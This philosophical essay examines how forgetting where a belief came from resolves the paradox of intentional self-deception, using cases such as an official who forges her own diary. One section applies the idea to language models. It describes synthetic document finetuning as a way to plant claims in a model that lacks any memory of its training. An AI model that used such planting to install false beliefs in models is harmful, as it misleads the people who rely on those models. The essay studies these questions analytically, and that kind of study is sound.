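# Forgetting where a belief came from: the temporal answer to the dynamic paradox of self-deception, in people and in trained models

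## The dynamic paradox of self-deception and the answer from forgetting

People who deceive themselves hold a false belief against their own evidence because of a wish, a fear or some other emotion. Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, gives the example of a woman whose business is failing. She has seen the signs and is intelligent enough to understand them, but she wants the business to succeed and would be ashamed if it failed, so she takes out a loan, believing that profits are coming. People say every day that others are deceiving themselves, but philosophers agree on very little about self-deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) lists among the open questions whether people deceive themselves on purpose, whether the resulting state is a belief at all, and whether they are morally responsible for it.

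Much of the disagreement about self-deception comes from comparing it with ordinary deception. When one person deceives another, the deceiver knows, or at least correctly believes, that some claim is false, and deliberately gets the victim to believe it. The traditional account gives self-deception the same structure, with a single person in both roles. This account separates self-deception from honest error, which nobody intends, and explains why people blame self-deceivers for what they have done to themselves. But it also creates two paradoxes, one from what the deceiver believes and the other from what the deceiver intends.

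### How the two paradoxes arise

The static paradox concerns the self-deceiver's state of mind. Write p for the claim she deceives herself into believing, for instance that her business will recover. The argument then runs:

1. Whoever deceives someone into believing p believes that p is false.
2. Whoever falls for the deception believes that p is true.
3. In self-deception the deceiver and the victim are the same person.
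4. So the self-deceiver believes that p is false and believes that p is true.

The conclusion sounds impossible partly because of an assumption about time that the list leaves out. Someone who believed on Monday that p is false and believes on Friday that it is true has merely changed her mind. *Real self-deception* (Mele 1997) notes that the comparison with lying implies at least that a self-deceiver starts with one belief and ends with the other, and that some theorists then infer that she must at some point hold both. The inference is tempting because the two beliefs do overlap in ordinary lying. The liar still disbelieves the story while the victim believes it, and *The Puzzle of Self-Deception* (Baghramian and Nicholson) lists this overlap as an implication of the conventional definition.

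It would be a formal contradiction to say that a person both believes p and does not believe p, but not to say that they believe p and also believe its negation, even when the two beliefs overlap. The second state is strange, though perhaps possible if the person never considers the two beliefs together. The static paradox is most serious when the person is fully aware of both beliefs at the same moment.

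The dynamic paradox concerns the process, and it would remain even if somebody disposed of the static one:

1. Deceiving is something people do intentionally.
2. Whoever does something intentionally knows that she is doing it.
3. So the self-deceiver knows that she is trying to make herself believe something false.
4. Nobody falls for a trick while knowing exactly what the trickster is up to.
5. So the attempt fails.

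Dropping the strategy does not obviously help. Mele points out that deceivers normally succeed by carrying out a plan, and it is hard to see how the self-deceiver could deceive herself without one.

A weaker intention might avoid the paradox. José Luis Bermúdez, in *Self-deception, intentions, and contradictory beliefs* (2000), distinguishes three things a self-deceiver might intend, which Scott-Kakures (2012), in *Can You Succeed in Intentionally Deceiving Yourself?*, orders by strength. She might intend to acquire a certain belief, intend to acquire it while holding it to be false, or intend to acquire a false belief. Only in the last and strongest case is falsehood part of what she intends. In a commentary printed alongside Mele's article, Bermúdez argued that a plan to believe p whether or not it is true is not obviously self-defeating, because people can reconcile the plan with the belief,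 for example by telling themselves that the evidence turned out to be so good that they would have believed p anyway.

That may happen, but it takes some luck with the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more doubtful, and says that even a bare intention to acquire a belief for reasons unconnected with the evidence is unlikely to succeed if the person is clearly aware of that intention. This seems right in general, because "I arranged to believe this" gives nobody a reason to think the belief is true. The dynamic paradox therefore applies to any planted belief, not just to deliberate falsehoods. A planted belief is one that somebody brings about by a process chosen to produce it whether or not it is true.

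### Who needs the answer from forgetting

A few philosophers, including Mary Haight and David Kipp, accept both arguments and conclude that literal self-deception cannot occur. Most others reject one of the premises.

Deflationists deny that self-deception requires an intention to deceive oneself. On Mele's account, a person deceives herself when her wishes bias how she handles the evidence. He describes an academic called Don, whose paper has just been rejected and who hopes that the journal was wrong. Don reads the referees' comments, decides that they missed a crucial and complicated point, and concludes that their objections do not justify the rejection. Some weeks later, in a calmer mood, he rereads everything and sees that the referees were right. Don need not have known at the start that his paper was bad, or have tried to hide this from himself. Mele offers four conditions that he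 takes to be jointly sufficient for entering self-deception: the belief is false; the person's motives bias how she treats relevant data; this biased treatment causes the belief in the normal way; and the data she has favour the opposite conclusion. The conditions do not include an intention to deceive oneself or a prior belief in the truth, so neither paradox arises.

Intentionalists think this leaves something out. Their best argument is what Bermúdez calls the selectivity problem. People want many things to be true without slanting the evidence for them, so a wish alone cannot explain why someone slants it in one case and not in another, whereas an intention to acquire the belief could. Mele replies that the consequences of being wrong vary. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* recounts his example of a CIA officer accused of treason. His parents would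 suffer terribly if they wrongly concluded that he was guilty, while the agents who work under him would be in danger if they wrongly concluded that he was innocent, so the two groups demand different amounts of evidence even if both hope he is innocent. Bermúdez answers that people often lower the amount of evidence they require in this way and still do not deceive themselves. The dispute has not been settled.

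The deflationary account seems simpler for everyday cases, and Van Leeuwen reports that the common way out of the dynamic paradox is to deny that self-deceivers intend to deceive themselves. But this does not show that planned self-deception is impossible. Mele himself calls it "unproblematically possible" to deceive oneself intentionally, though he thinks the clear cases are remote from what people ordinarily have in mind. So whichever side is right about Don, there is still the question of how such a plan could work.

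Only intentionalists, who hold that self-deceivers plan their own deception, have to explain how the planner can fall for the plan. They have tried two kinds of partition. The first divides the mind at a single time, so that one part deceives another, or at least so that a boundary separates the intention from the belief. Baghramian and Nicholson report the standing objection to the stronger versions, that a part of the mind capable of deceiving another needs its own aims and beliefs and begins to look like a second person. The second kind, the temporal solution, separates earlier from later. The deceiver and the deceived are the same undivided person at different times, and she loses her knowledge of the plan in between. Deflationists don't need this solution because their account involves no plan to forget.

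### The official who covers her tracks

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the temporal solution with an official who has taken part in something illegal. She destroys the records of what she did and writes false ones, including diary entries and emails, knowing that she will probably forget all this within a few months. When investigators look into her conduct a year later, she has forgotten the tampering. She consults the records, finds that they clear her, and sincerely believes that she was not involved.

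Here p is the claim that she was not involved. Her state of mind changes over the year as follows.

| Date | What she believes about her involvement | What she intends | What she knows of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of the tampering | She was involved | To believe later that she was not | All of it |
| The months between | The memory fades and her belief goes with it | Nothing further; she has done her part | Less and less |
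| The investigation, a year on | She was not involved | Nothing that concerns this belief | Nothing |

The static paradox requires a date on which she believes both that she was involved and that she was not, and the table has no such date. During the middle months she may believe neither, if she forgets the wrongdoing before she reads the diary.

The dynamic paradox arises only if the official knows of the trick and falls for it at the same time, which she never does. When she forges the diary to deny her involvement, she knows of the trick and still believes she was involved. By the day of the investigation, she falls for the trick and no longer knows there was one. The self-deceiver does know what she is doing, and nobody falls for a trick she sees through, but these two facts apply to the official in different years. The argument treated a process lasting a year as if it took place in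 a moment. Roy Sorensen gave roughly this diagnosis in *Self-deception and scattered events* (1985). According to Baghramian and Nicholson, he regards self-deception as a "temporally scattered" event and thinks that paradox arises when people mistake one part of that event for the whole.

By the end of the year the official no longer intends any deception, which raises the question of whether she still counts as the deceiver. Scott-Kakures observes that one person can deceive another without still intending to when the victim comes to believe the lie. A liar who died after telling the lie but before the victim believed it would still have deceived the victim, much as a golfer can sink a putt without doing anything more once the ball is rolling. (He goes on to deny, for other reasons, that people in the official's position deceive themselves intentionally.) The ordinary fading of memory completes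 the official's plan without her attending to it, and is an example of what the philosopher Mark Johnston calls "autonomous means".

The official is the planter of the belief in the first year and the later believer in the second. The solution depends on a forgetting condition: the later believer must no longer connect her belief with the way it was planted. Philosophers dispute how much she has to forget to meet this condition, and whether a case like hers counts as self-deception at all. But the example shows that the plan is coherent, provided there is a gap in her memory. In the story, that gap depends on time and some luck, and if she had had a better memory, her plan would have failed by the time of the investigation.

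### How a language model comes to hold a claim

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word, or fragment of a word, is. The computation depends on a very large collection of numbers called weights. In pretraining, developers run the program over an enormous body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the words that actually came next more probable. If thousands of documents treat Paris as the capital of France, these adjustments accumulate until the model completes sentences about France accordingly. Finetuning is further training, usually on far fewer texts that developers choose for a purpose, such as sample answers in the style they want. Developers call all refinement after pretraining "post-training", and according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements in capability increasingly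 come from this stage. Developers can also use finetuning to plant a particular claim, for instance by training a model on generated documents that treat the claim as true. This technique is called synthetic document finetuning.

After training, the weights stay fixed in ordinary use. The context changes from one conversation to the next. It is the text available to the model while it answers: the developer's instructions, the user's question, any documents the user has supplied, and the exchange so far. If a user pastes in a newspaper article, the model can name the newspaper a claim came from because the name is in the context. A claim that comes from the weights has no such label. Training changes the weights without keeping a record in the model of which document changed which weight, or when. A model can often name the person who first proved a theorem because its training texts mention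 them, but that is information about the theorem, not a memory of reading about it. Some products save notes from earlier conversations and insert them into later contexts. Those notes cover conversations, not training, so they don't provide an episodic memory of training either, meaning a memory of training as something the model went through.

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words like "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human than they are. Researchers have mostly kept using the words, but have tied them to behaviour that can be checked. To find out when models lie, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, first had to find out what a model believes. They looked for answers that stay consistent across related questions, and found that larger models pass such consistency checks more often. *Beliefs and Behavior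 in Language Models* (2026) treats a belief as a hidden state that can be inferred from some of a model's outputs and used to predict others. Attributing such states to early models was not necessarily productive, but highly capable models are coherent enough for the attribution to predict their behaviour well.

In this working sense, a model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome if it gives Rome as the location, routes a walking tour of Rome past the tower, and calculates that the tower is a few streets from the Colosseum. A single sentence placing the tower in Rome would not be enough. A consistent pattern would still not show that the model has a mind or any experience of being convinced. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* concedes that a sceptic could accept all its results and still refuse to call the state a belief. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When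 We Talk to Language Models*, speaks of "quasi-beliefs" instead. The behavioural sense is enough to begin with for the temporal solution, because the first question is whether a planted claim still guides answers after the information about its planting is gone.

Models seem to have an advantage over the official, who needed a year and a poor memory to forget. A model finishes training with the claim in its weights but no episodic memory of the training, and this holds for every claim it acquires that way, true or false, planted or not. If the forgetting condition requires only that the later believer not remember the planting, a trained model appears to meet it automatically.

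Whether it really does is less clear. The official lost her memory of the planting, whereas a model never had one. On Chalmers's view the gap is wider still, because he thinks that a user talks to an entity bound to the memory thread of one conversation, and no such entity existed during training. Developers also usually do the planting, so the planter and the later believer are different agents. Perhaps neither point matters, if the later believer only has to lack the information. But there is some reason to doubt that missing information is what makes the planting work. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that one of Meta's Llama models rated training documents in many subject areas as highly likely to be machine-written, and that its beliefs still shifted when the researchers trained it on them. A machine-written document can be accurate, so the model had not recognised the claims as false.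 Still, the official would hardly have trusted a diary that she could see was forged. Her plan works because she has forgotten. A model may have no memory of its training and yet hold its planted beliefs for some other reason. It would then meet the forgetting condition, but forgetting would not explain why the planting worked.

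## What the later believer has to forget

After a year, the official who forged her diary remembers nothing about the tampering, so she meets the forgetting condition. Because she has forgotten all of it, we can learn little from her case about which parts of the forgetting mattered. A better test is to imagine restoring her memories one at a time and to ask each time whether she would still believe that she was not involved.

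She has lost five things that might matter:

- the planting event, which is the evening when she wrote the false entries;
- the intention to make herself believe that she was not involved;
- her earlier belief that she was involved;
- the unreliability of the evidence, meaning the fact that the diary is false;
- the link between her present belief and any of these.

### Giving the memories back one at a time

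Suppose the official remembers the evening, but only as one when she wrote several weeks of diary entries at once. This is a little odd, but people do fall behind with their diaries, so her belief would survive. The memory might even strengthen it, because she now recalls writing the record she relies on. The memory threatens her belief only if she remembers forging the entries, and then she also remembers that the diary is false.

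Some plans include acts that a person could hardly remember without doubting the belief they were meant to produce. Scott-Kakures describes Sammy, a mathematician with no real friends, lovers or hobbies, whose family has a history of early Alzheimer's disease. Sammy expects that he will one day be unable to do mathematics or even enjoy having done it, so he arranges to believe in old age that his life was rich in human connections. He fills notebooks with imaginary friendships, love affairs and travels. He offers money to people on social media for photographs, postcards and letters about intimacies that never happened, and he arranges for a trustee to deliver everything when it is likely to work. Many years later, a volunteer at an Alzheimer's centre suggests looking in the boxes marked "friends" and "travels", and Sammy is delighted by what he finds. He could remember filling the notebooks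 and suppose that he had been recording his life, but he could hardly go on trusting the letters if he remembered paying strangers for them.

How much harm a remembered intention does depends on what the person intended, because remembering some intentions also brings back damaging information. Bermúdez distinguished three such intentions in *Self-deception, intentions, and contradictory beliefs*. A nervous traveller who reads accident statistics to convince himself that flying is safe intends only to acquire a belief. Remembering this does him little harm, since he may well have found good evidence. If the official remembers intending to acquire a belief that she then held to be false, she also remembers her earlier disbelief. If she remembers intending to acquire a false belief, she also remembers that its falsehood was part of her aim, which is more damaging still.

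The intention may also have looked harmless from the start. Bermúdez (2017), in *Self-deception and Selectivity*, points out that someone can intend to make himself believe p without intending to deceive himself. He was replying to the philosopher Marko Jurjako, who had argued that intentionalists must say such intentions arise either by chance or from conscious decisions, which would over-intellectualise everyday self-deception. Bermúdez answers that an intention can come from how a person frames a situation. His example is a husband determined to believe in his wife's fidelity despite the evidence, who sees believing it as an act of trust and loyalty. Years later, such a husband could remember everything, including his decision to trust his wife, and still not see it as a plan to deceive himself.

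People often remember having thought otherwise without being troubled by it, but the official's earlier belief is more dangerous to her because it concerned her own conduct and she held it when the events were fresh. If she remembers that she then believed she was involved, she has something close to the testimony of the best available witness. Sammy would be in the same position if he remembered thinking, at thirty, that he had no friends. Someone who used to think a colleague dishonest, and now thinks well of him, has no similar reason to defer to her earlier self. Several of the standard examples plant beliefs about the planter's own past, so they probably exaggerate how much it matters in general to forget what one used to believe.

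Forgetting an earlier belief is also different from giving it up. The official has to stop believing that she was involved, or at least keep that belief from affecting what she now thinks, but she doesn't have to forget that she once believed it.

Information about the evidence affects a belief in yet another way. *From Self-Deception to Self-Control* (Correia, 2014) quotes a case from the philosopher Brian McLaughlin. Mary wants to miss an unpleasant meeting in three months' time, so she writes too late a date in her appointment book, expecting to rely on the book when the time comes. Suppose that three months later she remembers only that one of the dates in the book is wrong. She would have less reason to trust any of them, and would probably ring somebody to check. Her memory would weaken her reason for thinking that the meeting was on the day in the book, without showing that it was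 on another day. Epistemologists call this an undercutting defeater. Evidence that the belief is false, such as the official's memory of her earlier belief, is a rebutting defeater. An undercutting defeater weakens a belief only if the belief depends on the evidence in question. If a colleague who had never seen the book confirmed the date to Mary, the book's unreliability would no longer matter.

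The remaining candidate is the link between the memory and the belief. Mele discusses a woman who has set her watch a few minutes fast to make herself punctual. Some weeks later somebody asks her the time, and she looks at the watch and says "11:10". Asked whether the watch is accurate, she says that it is fast and that it is really a little earlier. Mele asks whether she holds contradictory beliefs, and lists several ways of describing her. One is that she has not forgotten setting the watch, but the memory is not salient and she does not draw the inference. If that is right, and if she does briefly believe that it is 11:10, then she can still recall that she set the watch fast, why she did it and that the watch is unreliable, but she has not connected these memories with her belief.

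Conversely, if the official remembered only that she had once arranged to have this belief, but not how or why, that would be enough to make her doubt it. So the link between the belief and her plan seems to matter most. Her other memories undermine the belief when they remind her of that link or when, like her earlier belief, they are evidence about p itself. But if she has only failed to make the connection, someone could easily restore it, as a single question did for the woman with the watch. Forgetting is safer for the plan because it leaves less for anyone to remind her of.

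### The atheist who remembers her plan

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an apparent counterexample to the idea that the later believer must at least lose the link. An atheist sets out to make herself believe in God because belief seems the best bet in case God exists. She could follow Pascal's advice, which Correia quotes, and act as though she already believed, taking holy water and having masses said. She eventually comes to believe, and she still remembers her original intention perfectly well. She concludes that God's grace led her to the truth even by this misguided path.

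She has forgotten none of the five things. She can recall the months of churchgoing, her reason for starting, her former atheism, and the fact that she was not weighing evidence, and she knows that her faith came from all this. The example is imaginary, but nothing in it seems psychologically far-fetched. So a planted belief can outlast full knowledge of its planting, and the forgetting condition is not strictly necessary. (If God does exist, her belief is true and she has not deceived herself. But she still planted it, since she chose a method that would have produced it either way.)

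Remembering the plan ought to undercut her belief, but she prevents this by also believing that the plan worked through God's grace. Bermúdez's believer responds to the memory of his plan by thinking that the evidence for p would have convinced him anyway, and he could in principle show that evidence to somebody else. Her response instead depends on the belief she planted, because if God does not exist there was no grace, and the holy water and the masses explain her faith completely. It may keep her convinced, but it is circular as a defence. Whether she is entitled to her faith is a further question.

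The reply also works only for certain claims. Someone who believes in God can think that God could turn a bad plan to good use. The official's belief that she was not involved gives her no such reason to trust a forged diary. If she remembered the forgery, her innocence would make it harder to explain, since innocent people have little reason to invent proof of where they were. She might tell herself that she had panicked and forged evidence for something true, and some people would manage this, but it is a much less natural story than the atheist's. So, unlike the atheist, she has to forget what she did, or very nearly.

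In the encyclopedia's summary of Sorensen and of Bermúdez's 2000 paper, the self-deceiver starts out disbelieving p and loses that disbelief over time. She then either forgets her original intention or comes to think it led her, by accident, to a truth she would have reached anyway. Only the first route involves forgetting, though she loses her disbelief in both. Sorensen's point about events scattered over time doesn't depend on forgetting either, since the atheist could herself report that she was scheming in one year and convinced in another.

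Forgetting is not sufficient either. When the volunteer asks Sammy whether he has many friends, he answers that he doesn't remember. By then he has completely forgotten his plan, but he still doesn't believe he had many friends. He comes to believe it only when they open the boxes. Forgetting removes an obstacle to the belief, but something else has to produce it, and new evidence can still destroy it. The official's forgetting would not help her much if the investigators showed her a bank transfer with her signature on it.

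### Autonomous means

The official and the atheist both rely on what Johnston calls autonomous means, which are processes that finish the work without their supervision. In a 1988 passage that Scott-Kakures quotes, Johnston says these processes can operate without the agent attending to them as a "means of producing in me the desired belief", and sometimes only if the agent does not. Examples include the fading of memory, a drug that causes amnesia, and the tendency to believe what one practises. People also use autonomous means outside self-deception, as when they put an alarm clock across the room because they expect to want something different in the morning.

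The two parts of Johnston's definition help to explain why the official has to forget and the atheist does not. The forged diary gives the official a reason to believe, and she would lose that reason if she knew where the entries came from, so her means do not permit attention. Going to church works, if it works, through habit and company, so the atheist can think every Sunday that she is there to make herself believe and may still come to believe. A planter who uses false evidence usually needs the later believer not to know that it is false, but a planter who relies on habit may not need such ignorance.

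Johnston also concluded that "no intentional act is intrinsically a self-deception or a forgetting". Someone who arranges misleading evidence and then takes an amnesia drug performs two intentional acts and intends their results. But the drug's effect is not something she does, and only later events turn her preparations into self-deception. Johnston wanted to show that when people use no such means, their self-deception comes from mental processes below the level of intention. Scott-Kakures replies that lies also depend on what happens after the liar has spoken, and that liars still deceive intentionally. The reply seems correct as far as it goes, but Johnston is still right that someone can cause her own forgetting without the forgetting being a further act she has to perform.

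### A weaker condition

The atheist keeps her belief without forgetting anything, so the forgetting condition must be weakened. A natural proposal is that the later believer need only lack an undefeated defeater. A defeater is information that removes a believer's justification, and it can itself be defeated, as when a colleague's confirmation makes up for Mary's doubts about her appointment book. The later believer can meet this weaker condition by forgetting or by having an answer ready.

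The proposal can be about how the belief lasts or about whether the person holds it reasonably. Bermúdez, in his commentary on Mele, objected to running these together. He wrote that no doubt a person ought not to believe p only because she caused herself to believe it, but that people can reconcile the two thoughts psychologically. It seems that a belief can last as long as the person recognises no defeater that she has left unanswered. For her to hold it reasonably, her answer also has to be a good one. The atheist's appeal to grace clearly meets the first standard, but it is doubtful whether it meets the second.

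Recognition matters because people often keep a belief by not looking. *Self-deception as omission* (Gibson, 2020) describes self-deception in two stages. First, biased but unplanned thinking produces a comforting belief. The person then declines to investigate it because she would prefer it to be true, though a reasonably careful look would have exposed the problem. Gibson illustrates the first stage with a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs ten cents. They could work out that it costs five, but whether they do so is up to them. Gibson holds self-deceivers responsible for deciding not to check, even if they never intended to acquire the belief.

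The official could combine this with forgetting. Suppose that some months after the forgery she vaguely remembers that something was odd about that evening, and chooses not to think about it. She could probably work out the rest, but her belief lasts because she never recognises the memory as a reason for doubt. This is perhaps a more realistic account of how such a plan would succeed than the original story, in which she forgets completely.

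The weaker condition explains what happens when the memories are given back, even though it may seem to amount to little more than the claim that people go on believing things when they recognise no reason to stop. Remembering an evening of diary-writing is harmless because it gives the official no reason to doubt the diary, whereas remembering a forgery gives her one. The condition also explains why the same memory can ruin one planted belief and leave another intact.

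A more serious objection is that some people keep a belief even after recognising a good reason against it and finding no answer. This certainly happens, and experiments on memory provide some evidence of how often. So the weaker condition is not necessary for every believer. It applies to people who are at least moderately responsive to reasons. The dynamic paradox also concerns such people, since it rests on the assumption that knowing the plan defeats it. For them, the weaker condition seems to be the right one.

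### Believing at will

All the planters so far have worked indirectly. Correia reports that most intentionalists accept that people cannot believe something merely because they wish to, though they can act as if it were true, undergo hypnosis, manipulate the information they will later rely on, or direct their attention away from unwelcome evidence. Forgetting is also important in a separate debate about whether anyone could acquire a belief directly, just by deciding to.

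Bernard Williams argued in *Deciding to Believe* (1973) that believing at will is impossible in principle, and not just beyond the powers that people happen to have. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To believe something is to take it to be true.
2. Someone who could acquire beliefs at will could acquire them whether or not they were true, and would know this.
3. She could not, in full consciousness, take something to be true while knowing that she had acquired the belief in that way.
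4. So whenever she succeeded, she would have to be unaware that she had done it.
5. But then it is hard to see how she could know that she had the ability at all.

Forgetting would solve the problem at step 3 but create the one at step 5. A woman who forgot each decision as soon as it took effect could keep the beliefs, but she would have no record of having succeeded.

Williams did not rule out slower methods such as drugs or hypnosis. He considered a man who wants to believe that his son is alive, although all the evidence is that the boy has drowned, and who might go to a hypnotist. Williams worried that the project would not stop at one belief. The man knows other things that imply his son is dead, and he would have to get rid of those too, and then of whatever pointed to them. Similarly, the official has to forget her plan and anything else that would reveal her involvement, such as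 the meetings she attended or the money she received, because someone who forgot only the planting would soon work out the truth from the rest.

Jonathan Bennett replied to Williams's main argument in *Why Is Belief Involuntary?* (1990) by describing an imaginary community called Credam. Its members occasionally will themselves into believing something because they think it would be good to believe it. A Credamite who does this immediately forgets that he acquired the belief this way. He can do it only with claims for which he already thinks there is some evidence. Before the act of will, he judges the opposing evidence to be stronger, though he could sanely judge it weaker, and afterward he does. Bennett thought that the story was coherent and that Williams had therefore not shown believing at will to be impossible. But he was left without an explanation of why people in fact can't do it.

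Forgetting in Credam is part of how the ability works, so nobody has to arrange it. The evidence is just as important. A Credamite who forgot his act of will and then found he had no reason for his belief would probably start to wonder about it. Because he can point to real evidence, nothing prompts him to ask where the belief came from.

A Credamite could also avoid the problem at step 5 by learning about the ability from watching his neighbours, or from a note he wrote just before using it, as long as the note did not say which belief he was about to acquire. He would then know that he had probably willed some of his beliefs, but not which ones. This gives him a slight reason to doubt each of his beliefs, but if the practice is rare, the reason is too weak to disturb any particular one. He can therefore know that he sometimes plants beliefs and still keep them, as long as he does not know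 that he planted a particular one.

J. Thomas Cook argued in *Deciding to Believe without Self-Deception* (1987) that a person can decide to believe something without having to hide the decision from herself. She need not forget the decision, but her assessment of the evidence has to change. Suppose a young researcher decides, for the sake of her career, to accept a theory that she considers badly supported, and whatever method she uses also makes the existing evidence look strong to her. Afterwards she can remember the decision, admit that she made it for a bad reason, and still believe the theory because of the evidence as she now sees it. A critic will say that the decision also produced her new view of the evidence, so the original doubt now applies to that view. She can answer that her earlier judgement was the distorted one. She may be right, but she cannot settle the matter by consulting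 her present judgement, because that is what the critic is questioning.

### Objections to the temporal solution

One objection is that most self-deception happens too fast for anyone to forget anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that it often seems instantaneous, as when a philosopher in the position of Mele's Don deceives herself while still reading the rejection letter. Intentionalists can try to shorten the time that forgetting needs. Bermúdez argued in his commentary on Mele that an intention may be open to introspection without being conscious at the time, and that only a conscious intention would spoil the plan. The philosopher would then resemble the woman with the fast watch, who could have remembered but didn't.

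That reply replaces forgetting with inattention, which brings back much of what the temporal solution was meant to avoid, namely a boundary within the mind at a single moment. Scott-Kakures adds that the philosopher would be mistaken about what she is doing, as well as unaware of her intention. She thinks she is finding out whether the article is good, but on this account she is trying to reach a particular verdict. It seems better to admit that the temporal solution explains slow cases and that something like Mele's motivated bias explains quick ones.

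The encyclopedia cites Neil Levy (2004) for another objection, that the slow cases often lack the tension of ordinary self-deception. In his commentary on Mele, Kent Bach illustrates this tension with a self-deceived husband who has to keep pushing away the thought that his wife is unfaithful, because it keeps occurring to him. If it hardly ever did, Bach says, he would not count as self-deceived. Sammy has no such thought to push away when he reads his letters.

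This objection is largely right. Complete forgetting solves the paradox by removing the awareness that would make the believer uneasy, so the more completely she forgets, the less the result looks like everyday self-deception. The intentionalist can reply that the process may include a tense period. An official who half remembers the forgery, and changes the subject when a colleague mentions that month, fits Bach's description quite well until her memory has faded completely.

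Some philosophers conclude that the finished state is not self-deception. McLaughlin calls cases like Mary's "self-induced deception", partly on the grounds that a self-deceived person's belief must be unwarranted, whereas someone in Mary's position may believe exactly what her evidence supports. Donald Davidson held that such a case is "not a pure case of self-deception", because the intention that produced the belief does not sustain it and nothing about it need be irrational. Robert Audi, in another commentary on Mele, speaks of self-caused deception and argues that whether people are self-deceived depends more on the state they are in than on how they got there. A perfect replica of a self-deceived person would be self-deceived as soon as it was created, despite having no history. By the same standard, someone wholeheartedly convinced by a forged diary is in the same state as anyone else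 who has trusted a bad source.

Scott-Kakures offers the intentionalist a reply to McLaughlin. When one person successfully deceives another, the victim's evidence usually warrants his belief, so a warranted belief might just be the mark of a really successful self-deception. Mele suggests in a note that motive may matter more to people's judgement than they realise. In his time-lag example, a prankster named Ike writes a falsehood in his diary and later believes it. In Mele's variation, Ike has embarrassed himself in class and writes ironically that he was brilliant, partly because he strongly wants to think of himself as exceptionally intelligent. If Ike later reads the entry and believes it, more people might be inclined to call this self-deception, although the diary and the forgetting have not changed. Whether people use the word seems to depend at least as much on the person's wishes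 as on the structure of the plan.

Scott-Kakures rejects the intentionalist description for a different reason. He imagines someone who stands to win a large wager if he comes to believe p by deceiving himself unintentionally. The obvious way is to arrange misleading evidence and later consult it in good faith to find out whether p is true. But Sammy does the same thing, so one plan would serve for both intentional and unintentional self-deception. This isn't puzzling when two people are involved. Iago intentionally deceives Othello about Desdemona, and Othello unintentionally misleads himself while trying to find out the truth. Sammy is one person, and when he opens the boxes he is only trying to find out about his life. The reasons he had as a young man explain why the boxes are there, but he doesn't believe what he reads for those reasons.

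To support this, Scott-Kakures borrows an example of Mele's in which Ann will receive $10,000 if she offends Bob unintentionally. Ann knows that she is curt on the telephone when she is busy, so she takes on some engrossing work, and when Bob rings she offends him. She planned this, but she did not offend him intentionally. Sammy, likewise, intentionally creates the conditions in which he will deceive himself unintentionally. The argument is persuasive about how to describe Sammy, and it gives intentionalists a reason not to use him as their model. It does less to undermine the answer to the dynamic paradox. The paradox was supposed to show that such a plan must fail, and Scott-Kakures agrees that Sammy's could succeed. The argument also does not depend on forgetting in particular, since Ann does not have to forget about the money and only has to be too busy to think of it.

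The remaining objection is that forgetting the plan may lead to a regress. If the official needs to forget her plan, she presumably has to plan to forget it. But then she also needs to forget that second plan, which seems to require a third. The political theorist Jon Elster gave a related reason for pessimism in 1983. Scott-Kakures reports that Elster thought beliefs are essentially by-products, states that people cannot bring about "intelligently and intentionally", and that indirect attempts to produce such states tend to fail too. Forgetting looks like a good example, since trying hard to forget something keeps it in mind.

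The regress starts only if each act of forgetting needs a separate intention. With autonomous means, one process can remove everything. A drug that erases the memory of a whole evening erases the decision to take it as well as the forgery, and ordinary forgetting does the same more slowly and less reliably. The planter does have to consider traces, such as an empty bottle or a pharmacy receipt, but these are limited in number and she can deal with them before she starts. Elster's point about control is stronger. Someone who deceives another person can watch the victim's reaction and adjust the story, but the official has to prepare everything in advance, because checking whether she has forgotten would remind her of what she did.

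## How people keep a belief and lose its source

The official's plan needs only ordinary forgetting, because she can consult her diary later. Someone who planted a belief in herself without leaving evidence would have to remember the claim but forget how she came by it. Psychologists use the term "source memory" for memory of where, when or from whom a person learned something. Source memory does sometimes fail while the claim is remembered, but experiments suggest that she could not rely on this happening.

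### How people work out where a memory came from

Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, proposed that people infer where a memory came from rather than retrieve a label stored with it. A memory of something a person saw usually contains more colour, sound and spatial detail than a memory of something she imagined, and she can often tell the two apart quickly on that basis. If the question matters to her, she can also reason more slowly, looking for other memories that support or contradict her first impression and asking whether the supposed source is plausible given what else she knows.

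Both kinds of judgement can go wrong, because the memory may be vague and the reasoning may be biased. An encyclopedia entry, also called *Source Monitoring*, gives everyday examples. People wonder whether they took their medication or only thought about taking it, and they tell a joke to the person who told it to them. More seriously, a witness may not know whether she saw the defendant with a knife or only heard about the knife later.

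This account makes the temporal solution more plausible in one respect. Suppose that a year after the forgery the official has a faint image of herself writing at her desk late at night. If she already believes that she was not involved, she will probably take this for a memory of keeping her diary as usual, since that is the most plausible origin she can think of. Her planted belief would then help to hide how she acquired it. A mistaken source may even protect the belief better than a missing one, because someone who thinks she read something in a newspaper may be less likely to wonder how she knows it than someone who has no idea.

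### Patients who learn a fact and forget the lesson

The most striking cases come from people with amnesia. In 1911 the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède read a story to a woman with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder associated with alcoholism. When questioned a few minutes later, she could recall some details, but she denied that anyone had read her a story and said the idea had passed through her mind by chance. Seventy years later, Schacter, Tulving and Wang taught obscure facts, such as Theodore Roosevelt's world record for shaking hands, to a young man with a severe head injury. After twenty minutes he could recall or recognise more than half of them, but he remembered where he had learned them only 11% of the time.

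Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan (1984), in *Retrieval without Recollection*, describe both cases and point out that each patient had only one teacher. Healthy people who forget a source often confuse two possible teachers. These patients could not make that mistake, so nobody could tell whether their forgetting differed in kind from that of healthy people.

The researchers had two experimenters teach made-up facts, such as that Bob Hope's father was a fireman, to eight patients with disorders ranging from early Alzheimer's disease to encephalitis. Because the facts were invented, the patients could not have learned them anywhere else. One experimenter would ask a question and supply the answer, and the same question came up again after one or four others. Easy questions in between, such as what Al Capone did, made it natural for patients to say they knew an answer from school or the newspapers.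 Whenever a patient got a made-up fact right, the researchers asked how he or she knew it. They counted naming the wrong experimenter as source forgetting, and claiming to have guessed or to have learned the fact elsewhere as source amnesia.

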